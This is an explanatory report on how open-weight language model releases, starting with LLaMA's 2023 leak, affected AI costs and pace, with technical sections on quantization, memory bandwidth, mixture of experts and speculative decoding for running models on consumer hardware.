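# Effects of open-weight model releases on the cost and pace of AI development

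## What are open-weight models, and what followed the release of LLaMA in 2023?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Most of the well-known examples are large language models, which generate text, such as Meta's Llama series, Alibaba's Qwen, and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed models, which people can use only through the developer or a licensed host. Since early 2023, hobbyists, academics and companies have run open-weight models on ordinary computers and adapted them at low cost, and many observers have concluded that free weights make AI cheaper and speed up its development. How far this is true depends first on which costs a free download removes.

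### Costs paid once and costs paid on every use

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, a July 2026 article in Scientific American, compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm turns during training until the system can predict text. Engineers measure a model's size by its number of weights, so a "7B" model has seven billion. The model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of words; one token is about three quarters of an English word. To write an answer, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts the next.

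Pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, sets the weights by running the model over enormous amounts of text. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which a team at Meta described its first widely used language models, gave unusually full figures for this stage. The largest model had 65 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about three weeks on 2,048 A100s, the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia then sold for such work, or just over a million GPU-hours. These figures cover only the final run. The four final runs in the paper used 777 megawatt-hours in total, but the team estimated that the whole project used 2,638 megawatt-hours over about five months. Experiments and discarded attempts presumably account for most of the difference.

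Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. It takes far less computing time than pretraining. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reported in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model to make Alpaca in three hours on eight A100 GPUs. That is 24 GPU-hours, compared with the 82,432 Meta used to pretrain the same model.

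Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Every token the model reads or writes takes computation, so the total cost of inference grows for as long as anyone uses the model.

Training costs and inference costs trade off against each other. If F is the cost of training, c is the cost of inference per token, and N is the number of tokens the model will process over its life, the total cost is F + cN. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published scaling laws for getting the best performance from a given F. They recommended, for example, training a 10B model on 200 billion tokens. Touvron and colleagues objected that a developer who expects heavy use should also consider c, which is lower for a smaller model. If training a smaller model long enough to match a larger one costs an extra ΔF, and running it saves Δc per token, the smaller model is cheaper overall once N exceeds ΔF/Δc.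 Touvron and colleagues therefore trained their 7B model on a trillion tokens, and found that it was still improving.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it has already paid F. Each downloader pays c for their own tokens, plus the cost of any fine-tuning. The release spares other people from repeating the pretraining, though it does not in itself make pretraining cheaper. Because Meta had designed LLaMA for a low c, the computation left to downloaders was small enough for a laptop.

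### Open-weight, open-source and closed

People often use "open-weight" and "open-source" as synonyms, but Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American that this is a mix-up. An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study and change how it works, although researchers and standards bodies disagree about how much of the training process that includes. A developer can release a model's weights but keep the training data and training code private.

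Most developers of open-weight models keep a good deal private. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), an economic study from the University of Florida, scored open-weight models on six aspects of openness: weights, licence, training data, architecture, ease of fine-tuning and ease of inference. All the models earned full marks for weights. Of the ten listed as examples, none earned full marks for disclosing training data, and six earned no marks for it. Some licences allow any use, others add conditions for commercial users, and the one on Mistral's Large 2411 forbids commercial use, so a company may have a copy of the model but no right to sell a product built on it.

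The customer of a closed service sends text to the provider's servers, pays by the token or by subscription, and accepts the provider's rules. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning, but on their own terms. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without an internet connection, keep all data on the premises, retrain the model for any purpose (including one its developer would have refused), and move it from one hosting company to another. The developer cannot withdraw the model, since third parties can copy and redistribute the files. But the downloader has to find the hardware and keep the system working. Landay cautions that where the training history is secret, an organisation may not know what is in the model it has installed.

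### February and March 2023

Downloadable language models existed before LLaMA. Touvron and colleagues named four families of them (OPT, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and GLM) and judged none competitive with the stronger closed models of 2022. OpenAI had never published the weights of GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, and few people had the hardware to run it. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, estimated that models of that size usually needed several A100 GPUs, which cost more than $8,000 each.

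Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that researchers without large computing resources had been unable to study such models, which held back work on the models' bias and errors. Applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories could request the weights, but Meta would decide case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta published the code and described the training data, which came entirely from public sources, but restricted the weights, which is close to the reverse of a typical open-weight release today.

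LLaMA's 13B version scored higher than GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 46.9% to GPT-3's 43.9%. The release made roughly 2020-level performance accessible, but the best closed models were still ahead. Even after some fine-tuning, the 65B version scored 68.9% on MMLU, compared with 77.4% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002.

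According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, Meta lost control of the weights after a week, when someone posted a torrent (a file for peer-to-peer downloading) to the message board 4chan on 3 March. Someone else proposed adding the download link to Meta's public code repository. Meta sent the code-hosting site GitHub a takedown request over one user's copy. Its spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process but defended the release strategy, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

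On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published the first version of llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. He had earlier written a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Llama.cpp stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, a technique called quantization. This reduced the 7B model from about 13.5 gigabytes to 4 and the 13B model to just under 8. Willison had the 7B model running on his laptop that night and the 13B model the next morning.

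People also got LLaMA running on smaller machines, though very slowly. On 12 March Artem Andreenko ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, with 4 gigabytes of memory, at about ten seconds per token. On 13 March Anish Thite had LLaMA working on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. At those rates, an answer of a hundred words, or about 133 tokens, takes 22 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and nearly an hour on the phone. These demonstrations were too slow for practical work, but they showed how little hardware was needed to run the model. By 22 March the hobbyist site Hackaday was suggesting, as a rule of thumb, that anything with more than 4 gigabytes of memory could run LLaMA. Its writer added that training such a model still took 2,048 A100s three weeks.

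### "We Have No Moat"

The most widely quoted interpretation of these weeks came from inside Google. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer there, published an internal memo in early April, according to Fortune (2023), and a person familiar with the matter told Fortune that his colleagues shared it thousands of times. On 4 May, Patel and Ahmad (2023) made the text public in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, written for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis. They said that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it.

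Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. He wrote that outsiders were achieving with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion, and were doing it in weeks rather than months. He thought their best models were already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model once a comparable one was free. He also saw very large models as a handicap, because developers could improve small ones faster and each cheap fine-tuning could build on the last. He concluded that Google should publish the weights of some of its own small models, and that Meta had come out ahead because outsiders were now improving its architecture for free.

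The comparison of $100 with $10 million does not hold up well, because the $100 paid only for fine-tuning a 13B model that had already taken Meta 135,168 GPU-hours to pretrain. The claim of parity with ChatGPT also rested on weak evidence. Sernau relied on tests in which people or another AI model compared short conversations, which hide differences that harder tests reveal. In one test, users preferred Koala, a model from Berkeley, or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau himself called the method used in another test, for a model named Vicuna, suspect.

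Sernau was right about personal hardware, and the improvement was quick. He reported that people were running language models on a Pixel 6 at five tokens per second, about 130 times Thite's speed a few weeks before, though he did not say which model or how large. (His dates are not always reliable, as he places Gerganov's MacBook version on 18 March, a week after Willison wrote about using it.) In 2024 Willison could run Meta's Llama 3 70B on a high-end laptop, and in November 2026 he was using Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on his own laptop. Google also ended up doing what Sernau recommended. By 2026 both Google and OpenAI had families of open-weight models, alongside more capable systems that they kept closed.

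Sernau's prediction about model size was wrong. He expected the future to lie with models under 20 billion parameters, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Open models also did not overtake closed ones. A year after the memo, Llama 3 70B tied for fifth on a leaderboard of user preferences, behind Claude 3 Opus and several versions of GPT-4. In Moonshot's own benchmarks in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored above some recent American models but below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

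Moonshot's experience that month suggests why customers would still pay for a model whose weights are free. The company had said it would publish K3's weights by 27 July, yet three days after unveiling the model on 17 July, it had to stop accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Hardly any of those subscribers could have run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at home. They were paying for inference, which costs money even when the weights are free.

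### What observers said about acceleration

Touvron and colleagues hoped their release would "accelerate the development of large language models". On 13 March, within three weeks of the announcement, Willison wrote, "The moment this stuff is available for people to experiment with, things accelerate", and added that language models were arriving on personal devices much faster than he had expected. Sernau described an outpouring of innovation with only days between major developments, and said that experimenting had once taken the output of a large research organisation but now took one person an evening on a good laptop.

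Sernau's timeline has nine entries for the six weeks after the leak, which is fast, but only one of them, a set of models from the chip company Cerebras, involved pretraining from scratch. The rest are ports to smaller machines, fine-tuned variants and tools built around existing models. Adaptation therefore visibly sped up in the spring of 2023, but this doesn't establish whether faster adaptation brings better frontier models sooner. It is also impossible to tell how much of the activity the leak caused, because ChatGPT, released the previous November, had drawn many programmers to language models before anyone outside Meta had LLaMA. The large developers did not change course at once. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, observed that most of them were continuing to offer access only through their own portals and chatbots.

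### Who releases weights at the end of 2026, and why

Meta released Llama 2 later in 2023, under a licence that did allow commercial use with some conditions. By the end of 2026, the companies releasing open-weight models included Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi in China, Mistral in France, and Meta, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia in the United States. Amazon joined them with its first open-weight model, and Nvidia planned to expand its Nemotron family, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, a December summary of CNBC reporting.

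Moonshot gives away its expensive model in large part because it is short of computing power. American export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022, and a company that cannot serve all its potential users can reach more of them when others host its model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that opening the weights makes available computing capacity that other people have invested in. Moonshot still sells subscriptions and access to its own copy of the model.

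Other companies make their money from products and services that complement the model. Alibaba sells hosting and support for Qwen through its cloud business. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out servers, so both stand to gain when people run more models, whoever made them. Meta said in 2024 that selling access to models was not its business. Mistral at first gave away two smaller models under a permissive licence and charged for a larger one, much as OpenAI and Google now reserve their best systems for paying customers. American firms also have developers to win back. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, Chinese laboratories' models accounted for 73% of tokens in the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, and American ones for 19%. OpenRouter's users are not typical, however, and American models accounted for 81% of app downloads in the third quarter.

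Jamison and Yu tried to measure how much of the motive is immediate. They followed 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, and counted how many developers built on each one through Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Their theory has each owner raise a model's openness until the last increment costs exactly what it brings in:

Y = φX₁ + νX₂

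Here Y is the cost of a small increase in openness, mainly the help it gives imitators. X₁ is the number of additional developers it attracts now, and φ is what each is worth to the owner today, for instance as a buyer of hosting. X₂ is the improvement those developers bring to the owner's next model through the data, methods and bug reports they generate, and ν is the value of that improvement. Jamison and Yu conclude that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the costs, and that expected future gains make up the rest. When they estimated φ separately for four of the owners, only Alibaba's was clearly above zero.

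The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Nobody observes Y, so Jamison and Yu chose the cost figures that would make the companies' actual behaviour look sensible if φ were 2.5. They then estimated φ from those same figures and got 0.03. They report that repeating the procedure until the two values agreed was numerically unstable. Starting from 1 or 5 instead changed the magnitudes a great deal but not the ranking of present and future motives. The method also attributes to future motives whatever present revenue doesn't explain, so a company that released weights for prestige, or by misjudgement, would appear to be investing for the future. The link from developers to better models is also loosely estimated. In a sample of 62 pairs of successive models, a hundred more developers are associated with a next model about 0.05 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

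The sample also contains only open-weight models, a limitation that matters more for the question of why companies release weights at all. The estimates therefore concern how open a release is, in its licence, documentation and so on, and include no company that considered publishing its weights and decided against it. Still, one finding is consistent with OpenAI and Google holding back their best systems. Greater openness attracted more developers to weak models than to strong ones, and Jamison and Yu estimate that this advantage disappears at a quality score of about 0.43, below the 0.575 scored by the best model in the sample.

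If the reward for releasing free weights lies mostly in the future, their supply depends on companies continuing to expect that reward. According to UA.News, Wei Sun, chief analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thought that open models might steer work towards a company's cloud services and hardware, but was unsure that the models would bring in lasting revenue.

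## How does a large language model come to run on a consumer computer?

To run a downloaded model at home, a computer needs enough memory to hold the model and must read that memory fast enough to produce text at a tolerable speed. Nearly every technique that hobbyists have relied on since 2023 either shrinks the model or reduces how much of it the computer reads for each token.

### Memory and bandwidth

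The memory that the weights take up, in bytes, is

weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Most developers have published their weights in 16-bit formats (FP16 or BF16), so a 7B model needs 14 GB of memory. At 4 bits it needs 3.5 GB. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) compared Nvidia graphics cards with Apple computers at running open-weight models. The oldest Apple machine it used, with an M1 chip, has 8 GB of memory, which is enough for the 4-bit model but not the 16-bit one.

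The text that the model is working on takes up memory too. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, every layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, and consults the keys and values of all earlier tokens to predict the next one. Programs keep these lists in a cache so as not to compute them again. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × L × H × d × T × b

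where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) in each layer, d the length of each list, T the number of tokens so far, and b the bytes per number. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers and 32 heads with lists of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds about half a megabyte, and the 2,048 tokens that the model could handle at once take up 1.1 GB. In many later models several attention heads share one set of keys and values, a design that Google researchers published in 2023. Llama 3.1 8B therefore needs only a quarter as much per token, but it accepts 64 times as many tokens, and at full length its cache is slightly larger than its 16-bit weights.

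Speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory. To generate one token for one user, the processor has to read every weight the model uses and does very little arithmetic with each, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. This sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The M1 reads 68 GB per second, so it can generate at most 20 tokens per second with the 4-bit 7B model. Nvidia's top consumer card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory and reads 1,792 GB per second, so it can generate at most 128 tokens per second with the 7B model at 16 bits and 512 at 4 bits. When processing a prompt, however, the model can take in all the tokens together, so one reading of the weights serves many tokens and the speed of arithmetic matters more. The user waits for this step to finish before the first word appears.

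A 32B model needs 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which is too much for the 32 GB on an RTX 5090. At 4.5 bits it needs 18 GB and can generate at most about 100 tokens per second. That leaves 14 GB for the key-value cache, minus whatever the software uses. In a typical model of this size, with 64 layers and 8 key-value heads, each token adds about 0.26 MB to the cache, so 14 GB would hold about 50,000 tokens. The card has to read the cache as well as the weights for every new token, so with 32,000 tokens in the cache, the maximum speed drops to about 68 tokens per second.

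Actual speeds are lower, and the gap widens as the model shrinks. Javat and Kazakov ran Qwen3-8B on an RTX 5090 at 92 tokens per second in BF16, near the ceiling of 109. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, they reached 151 tokens per second, while the ceiling is close to 390. Once reading the weights takes only a few thousandths of a second, other delays make up a significant share of the total time. Software also affects speed. An older Nvidia engine ran the same NVFP4 model at 93 tokens per second, hardly faster than BF16.

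Kimi K3 is too large for any consumer graphics card. At exactly 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 TB. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, put the download at about 1.5 TB, which would fill the memory of 47 RTX 5090s. He estimated that running it at a practical speed would take 12 to 16 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre cards, at a total cost of 100 to 200 million yen.

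### Rounding the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number and stores a scale for converting them back. For example, a block might contain the four weights 0.13, −0.70, 0.34 and 0.06. Four bits can represent 16 values, and a simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7.

1. The scale is the largest weight, ignoring its sign, divided by 7, which here is 0.10.
2. Dividing each weight by the scale gives 1.3, −7, 3.4 and 0.6, which round to 1, −7, 3 and 1. The file stores these four numbers and the scale.
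3. When the model runs, the program multiplies the whole numbers by the scale and gets 0.10, −0.70, 0.30 and 0.10.

The errors are 0.03, 0, 0.04 and −0.04, and no error can be larger than half the scale, which is 0.05. With 3 bits, the whole numbers run only from −3 to 3 and the scale rises to 0.23, so the errors can be more than twice as large. With 2 bits, only −1, 0 and 1 remain, and three of the four weights become zero.

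One unusually large weight can cause the same problem in a block. If the second weight were −7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three would all round to zero, even at 4 bits. Practical formats therefore give each small group of weights its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model takes up 4.5 bits per weight.

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the average error. If neighbouring values are Δ apart and the errors are spread evenly across that gap, their variance is Δ²/12. An extra bit roughly halves Δ and so roughly quarters the variance.

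### GPTQ, AWQ and the llama.cpp formats

Rounding each weight to the nearest value causes errors that can add up in the output, so there are better ways to preserve what the model does. In August 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues published LLM.int8(), which stores most of a model's weights in 8 bits each and uses 16 bits for calculations involving unusually large inputs. That October, Elias Frantar and colleagues published GPTQ, which made it practical to store the weights of very large models in 4 or even 3 bits each.

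GPTQ rounds a model's weights in a way that aims to keep each layer's output on some sample text close to the original. For a layer with original weights W, rounded weights Ŵ and inputs X from the sample text, this means making ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. GPTQ rounds the weights in order, adjusting the remaining ones after each step to compensate for the error. Suppose that 0.13 and 0.34 in the example always receive the same input, so that only their sum, 0.47, matters. Plain rounding gives 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. GPTQ rounds 0.13 to 0.10, adds the missing 0.03 to 0.34, and rounds the resulting 0.37 to 0.40. The sum is then 0.50, which reduces the error from 0.07 to 0.03. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) shows that this procedure is mathematically the same as Babai's nearest-plane algorithm, a known method for finding a nearby point on a grid whose axes are not at right angles.

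Ji Lin, Song Han and colleagues at MIT published AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) in June 2023. AWQ also uses sample text, but only to find the weights that receive the largest inputs, because rounding errors in those weights affect the output most. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which would leave the result unchanged if there were no rounding. With a factor of 2, the weight 0.13 becomes 0.26, rounds to 0.30, and counts as 0.15 after the division. Doubling the weights halves their largest possible rounding error, as long as the larger values do not raise the scale of the block.

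Llama.cpp's formats need no sample text, although a user can supply some. The older 4-bit format, Q4_0, works much like the example above, with blocks of 32 weights. Q4_1 also stores an offset for each block, which helps where the weights are not centred on zero. In June 2023 Iwan Kawrakow contributed the "K-quants", which group 256 weights into a super-block and divide it into smaller blocks. They quantize the blocks' scales too, which saves space for finer scales. Q4_K_M, a common choice, also keeps some parts of the model at 6 bits. Kurt gives its size as about 4.5 bits per weight, but the reduction in file size he measured implies about 4.9.

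### How much quality does rounding cost?

Kurt quantized Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into 13 llama.cpp formats and gave each version the same five tests, covering mathematics, common sense, following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness. He also measured perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). The table shows some of his results, with bits per weight calculated from his file sizes.

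| Format | Bits per weight | Average of five tests | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16 | 69.5 | 77.6 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 69.4 | 77.5 | 7.33 |
| Q6_K | 6.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 7.35 |
| Q5_0 | 5.6 | 69.9 | 79.1 | 7.43 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 69.2 | 77.4 | 7.56 |
| Q4_0 | 4.6 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 68.1 | 73.2 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 8.96 |

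Rounding the weights to as few as about 5 bits each barely changes the test scores. Q5_0 scores above the original, almost certainly by chance. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The nine-point loss at 3.6 bits is far too large to be chance. Common-sense scores hardly fell at any bit width, so someone who tries a 3-bit model in casual conversation could easily miss the damage to its arithmetic.

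*Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) reports that Q4_K_M raised the perplexity of three models by between 1.9% and 4.8%, a range that includes the 3.3% calculated from Kurt's figures. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* reports results at lower bit widths for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. With GPTQ, perplexity rose from 11.0 to 12.0 at about 4 bits, to 15.2 at 3 bits, and to 358 at 2 bits, which makes the model useless. HPTQ, another method in the same comparison, kept perplexity to 22.6 at 2 bits, so the bit width at which a model becomes useless depends partly on the method.

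These tests may understate the loss from rounding for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer and so have more chances to go wrong. SiliconANGLE (2025) makes this point about Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights. Moonshot addressed the problem by including the rounding in training.

### Models trained for 4 bits

In quantization-aware training, the model computes its outputs with rounded weights, while the training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights and corrects that copy. Over many steps, training produces weights that still work after rounding. Benoit Jacob and colleagues at Google described the approach in 2017 for small image-recognition models on phones.

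Developers of large open-weight models have adopted 4-bit formats since 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 in MXFP4, a 4-bit format from an industry group that includes Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia. Moonshot AI trained K2 Thinking for 4-bit whole numbers, but only in the later stages of training and only in the largest part of the model. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3* model card, 4-bit training of K3 began at supervised fine-tuning, so the initial pretraining was still at higher precision. Each group of 32 weights in K3 has its own scale, according to the settings listed by SemiAnalysis. MXFP4 scales take 8 bits each, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight and the model's size to about 1.5 TB, rather than the 1.4 TB it would be at exactly 4 bits. Nvidia went further and used its own 4-bit format in the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Osman (2026) in *The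 Desktop Frontier*.

Awni Hannun, a developer of Apple's MLX software, ran K2 Thinking on two Macs with M3 Ultra chips at 15 tokens per second and reported "no loss in quality", according to InfoQ (2025). This is true in the sense that he ran the weights exactly as Moonshot released them. Outsiders can't check whether the model would have been better without the 4-bit training, because they have no 16-bit version to compare it with.

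### Mixture of experts and ordinary memory

When a model is still too large for a graphics card after quantization, llama.cpp can keep some of its layers in the computer's ordinary memory and have the main processor compute them. This is called offloading. It works, but it is slow, because ordinary desktop memory reads at perhaps 80 GB per second, less than a twentieth of the RTX 5090's rate. The time per token is the sum of two parts:

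bytes on the card ÷ card bandwidth + bytes in ordinary memory ÷ ordinary bandwidth

Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 43 GB in Q4_K_M. With a quarter of the model in ordinary memory and the rest on the graphics card, each token needs 0.135 seconds for the first part and 0.018 for the second, so the maximum speed is between six and seven tokens per second. Javat and Kazakov measured 2.3. When they compressed the model to about 3 bits per weight so that all of it fit on the card, it ran at 46.5. They attribute the low speed to the slow connection between the card and the rest of the computer, but llama.cpp normally keeps the weights stored in ordinary memory there during generation, so the main processor and its memory are more likely causes. Javat and Kazakov do not report the specifications of either.

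Apple's recent computers avoid the problem because all their processors share one pool of memory. An M3 Ultra with 96 GB held the same model at 4 bits and ran it at 13.1 tokens per second. A cheaper M4 Pro, with a third of the memory bandwidth, ran it at 5.1.

These speeds are for a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks ("experts"), and a component called a router picks a few for each token. Robert Jacobs, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed the idea in 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google applied it to large language models in 2017. It became common among open-weight models after Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. K3 has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 at a time, so only about 104 billion of its weights are active for each token.

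The total number of weights still determines how much memory the model needs, but the computer has to read only the active ones for each token. This suits machines with plenty of fairly slow memory. Qwen3-Next 80B has more weights than Llama 3.3 70B but uses only 3 billion per token, and the M4 Pro ran it at 52 tokens per second, ten times as fast as the Llama model. The M3 Ultra has greater bandwidth but was slightly slower, at 49, so bandwidth was no longer limiting its speed. Hannun could get 15 tokens per second from K2, which has a trillion weights, because it uses only about 32 billion of them at a time.

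Mixture of experts also makes offloading more practical. The card can hold the parts used for every token, such as the attention layers and the cache, while the experts sit in ordinary memory. Within weeks of Mixtral's release, Artyom Eliseev and Denis Mazur published a program that runs it this way, fetching experts when they are needed and keeping recently used ones on the card. In 2024, a group at Tsinghua University released KTransformers, which computes the experts on the main processor. In 2025, llama.cpp added an option for placing experts separately.

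With 28% of Qwen3-Next in ordinary memory, Javat and Kazakov list a speed of 4.7 tokens per second on the RTX 5090 (8.1 elsewhere in the paper), against 76 for a 2-bit version that fitted on the card. They offloaded by layer and do not mention placing the experts separately. The model reads only about 1.8 GB per token, and ordinary memory should supply 28% of that, or 0.5 GB, in about six thousandths of a second. Bandwidth therefore can't explain most of the slowdown, and the software set-up probably does. Users may get speeds this low, but the result is a poor guide to the limits of the technique.

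K3 has 104 billion active weights, so at 4.25 bits per weight a computer must read 55 GB for each token. A desktop that reads 80 GB per second from memory would generate about 1.4 tokens per second if its memory could hold 1.5 TB, but ordinary desktops can't hold that much. Reading the experts from a fast solid-state drive, at about 7 GB per second, would take around eight seconds per token, which is not much faster than LLaMA ran on a Raspberry Pi in March 2023.

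### Speculative decoding

A processor generating text for one user spends most of its time waiting for memory, so much of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. Speculative decoding uses this spare capacity. A small "draft" model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together, reading its weights only once. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and generates the next token itself.

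Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias at Google published the method in November 2022, and Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind published a very similar one in February 2023. Their rule for accepting guesses leaves the quality of the output unchanged, because the text has exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the program accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least as large as q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the large model does, in proportion to the difference.

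If the large model accepts each guess with probability α, and the draft model makes k guesses, one reading of the large model yields on average

(1 − α^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 3.4. For the 32B model on an RTX 5090, a 1B draft model at 4.5 bits would add 2.25 GB of reading for the four guesses to the 18 GB of the large model. The ceiling would then rise from 100 tokens per second to just under 300. An α of 0.8 is an assumption, and a draft model does better on predictable text such as computer code than on unusual prose. The Google team reported speeds two to three times as high on an 11B model, and the DeepMind team 2 to 2.5 times on a 70B one. Llama.cpp added the method in September 2023.

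The gain is smaller for a mixture-of-experts model, because the guesses may each use different experts, which means the computer has to read more of the model. It also shrinks when many people share one machine, since their requests use up the spare computing capacity.

### Throughput on consumer Blackwell cards

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) measures how models perform on a shared machine. Blackwell is Nvidia's 2025 chip generation, whose circuits can do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers. Knoop and Holtmann rented three kinds of Blackwell consumer card (the RTX 5060 Ti and 5070 Ti with 16 GB, and the 5090 with 32 GB), singly and in pairs, and tested four open-weight models in 79 configurations. They had small companies in mind, so the speeds they report are totals for several requests at once.

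Their direct comparison of formats used Qwen3-8B on one RTX 5090, with eight simultaneous requests and prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

| Format | Total tokens per second | Per request | Wait for first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 260 | 33 | 1.5 s |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 314 | 39 | 1.0 s |
| NVFP4 | 411 | 51 | 0.45 s |

The BF16 total is more than twice the single-user ceiling of 109, because each reading of the weights produces one token for each of the eight requests. AWQ shrinks the weights to about a quarter of their size but raised the total by only 21%. The card converts AWQ's weights back to 16 bits before calculating, and with long prompts much of the work is calculation. NVFP4 rounds both the weights and the numbers that pass between layers, so the card can do the arithmetic in 4 bits.

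Knoop and Holtmann report that the extra rounding in NVFP4 lowers scores by 2 to 4 percentage points. Qwen3-8B fell from 77.3% to 75.1% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and from 89.0% to 87.1% on GSM8K, an arithmetic test. Gemma 3 12B fell from 62.0% to 58.0% on MMLU and from 82.5% to 78.9% on GSM8K. Qwen's loss on GSM8K is small enough to be chance, but Gemma's is harder to dismiss as chance. With AWQ, Gemma scored 59.0% on MMLU and 82.0% on GSM8K, nearly matching its original GSM8K score. They could not measure any loss for gpt-oss-20b because OpenAI never released it at a higher precision.

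They recommend NVFP4 as the default on these cards, but it was slower than AWQ, an older format, when they ran Gemma 3 27B with four simultaneous requests on one RTX 5090. AWQ produced 112 tokens per second and NVFP4 produced 98. AWQ also scored slightly higher on all three of their quality tests for this model, so it looks like the better choice for anyone who wants to run Gemma, the largest of the four models.

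Prompt length affected performance more than the format did. Qwen3-8B in NVFP4 fell from 411 tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts to 232 with 16,000, because longer prompts require more calculation and a larger cache. With 8,000-token prompts, the wait for the first word was under half a second on the expensive 5090, but five seconds on the cheaper 5070 Ti and nearly ten on the 5060 Ti. With short prompts of about 256 tokens, even the 5060 Ti started to answer 128 simultaneous requests in 0.6 seconds and produced 2,114 tokens per second in total. That is enough for a small company's internal chatbot, though whether it is cheaper than paying a provider depends on how heavily the company uses it.

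### Which of these techniques needed open weights?

Several of the methods that help large models run on consumer computers did not depend on open-weight releases. Google and DeepMind developed speculative decoding in-house, and DeepMind tested it on Chinchilla, a model it never released. Quantization-aware training and large mixtures of experts also came out of Google years before LLaMA. A company that serves a closed model to millions of people saves money when its hardware reads fewer bytes per token, so it has good reason to develop such methods. Running a model on a personal device does not require open weights either. In December 2023 Google put Gemini Nano, a small closed model with 4-bit weights, on its Pixel 8 Pro phone.

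The academic work on quantization depended on open weights, though not on Meta's leak. Researchers need a model's weights in order to round them, and LLM.int8() and GPTQ tested their methods on OPT and BLOOM, large models whose weights were already available in 2022. Llama.cpp and its formats are the clearest product of the leak, since Gerganov wrote the program to run LLaMA, and volunteers then extended it to other models and machines. Expert offloading for home computers likewise followed the release of Mixtral.

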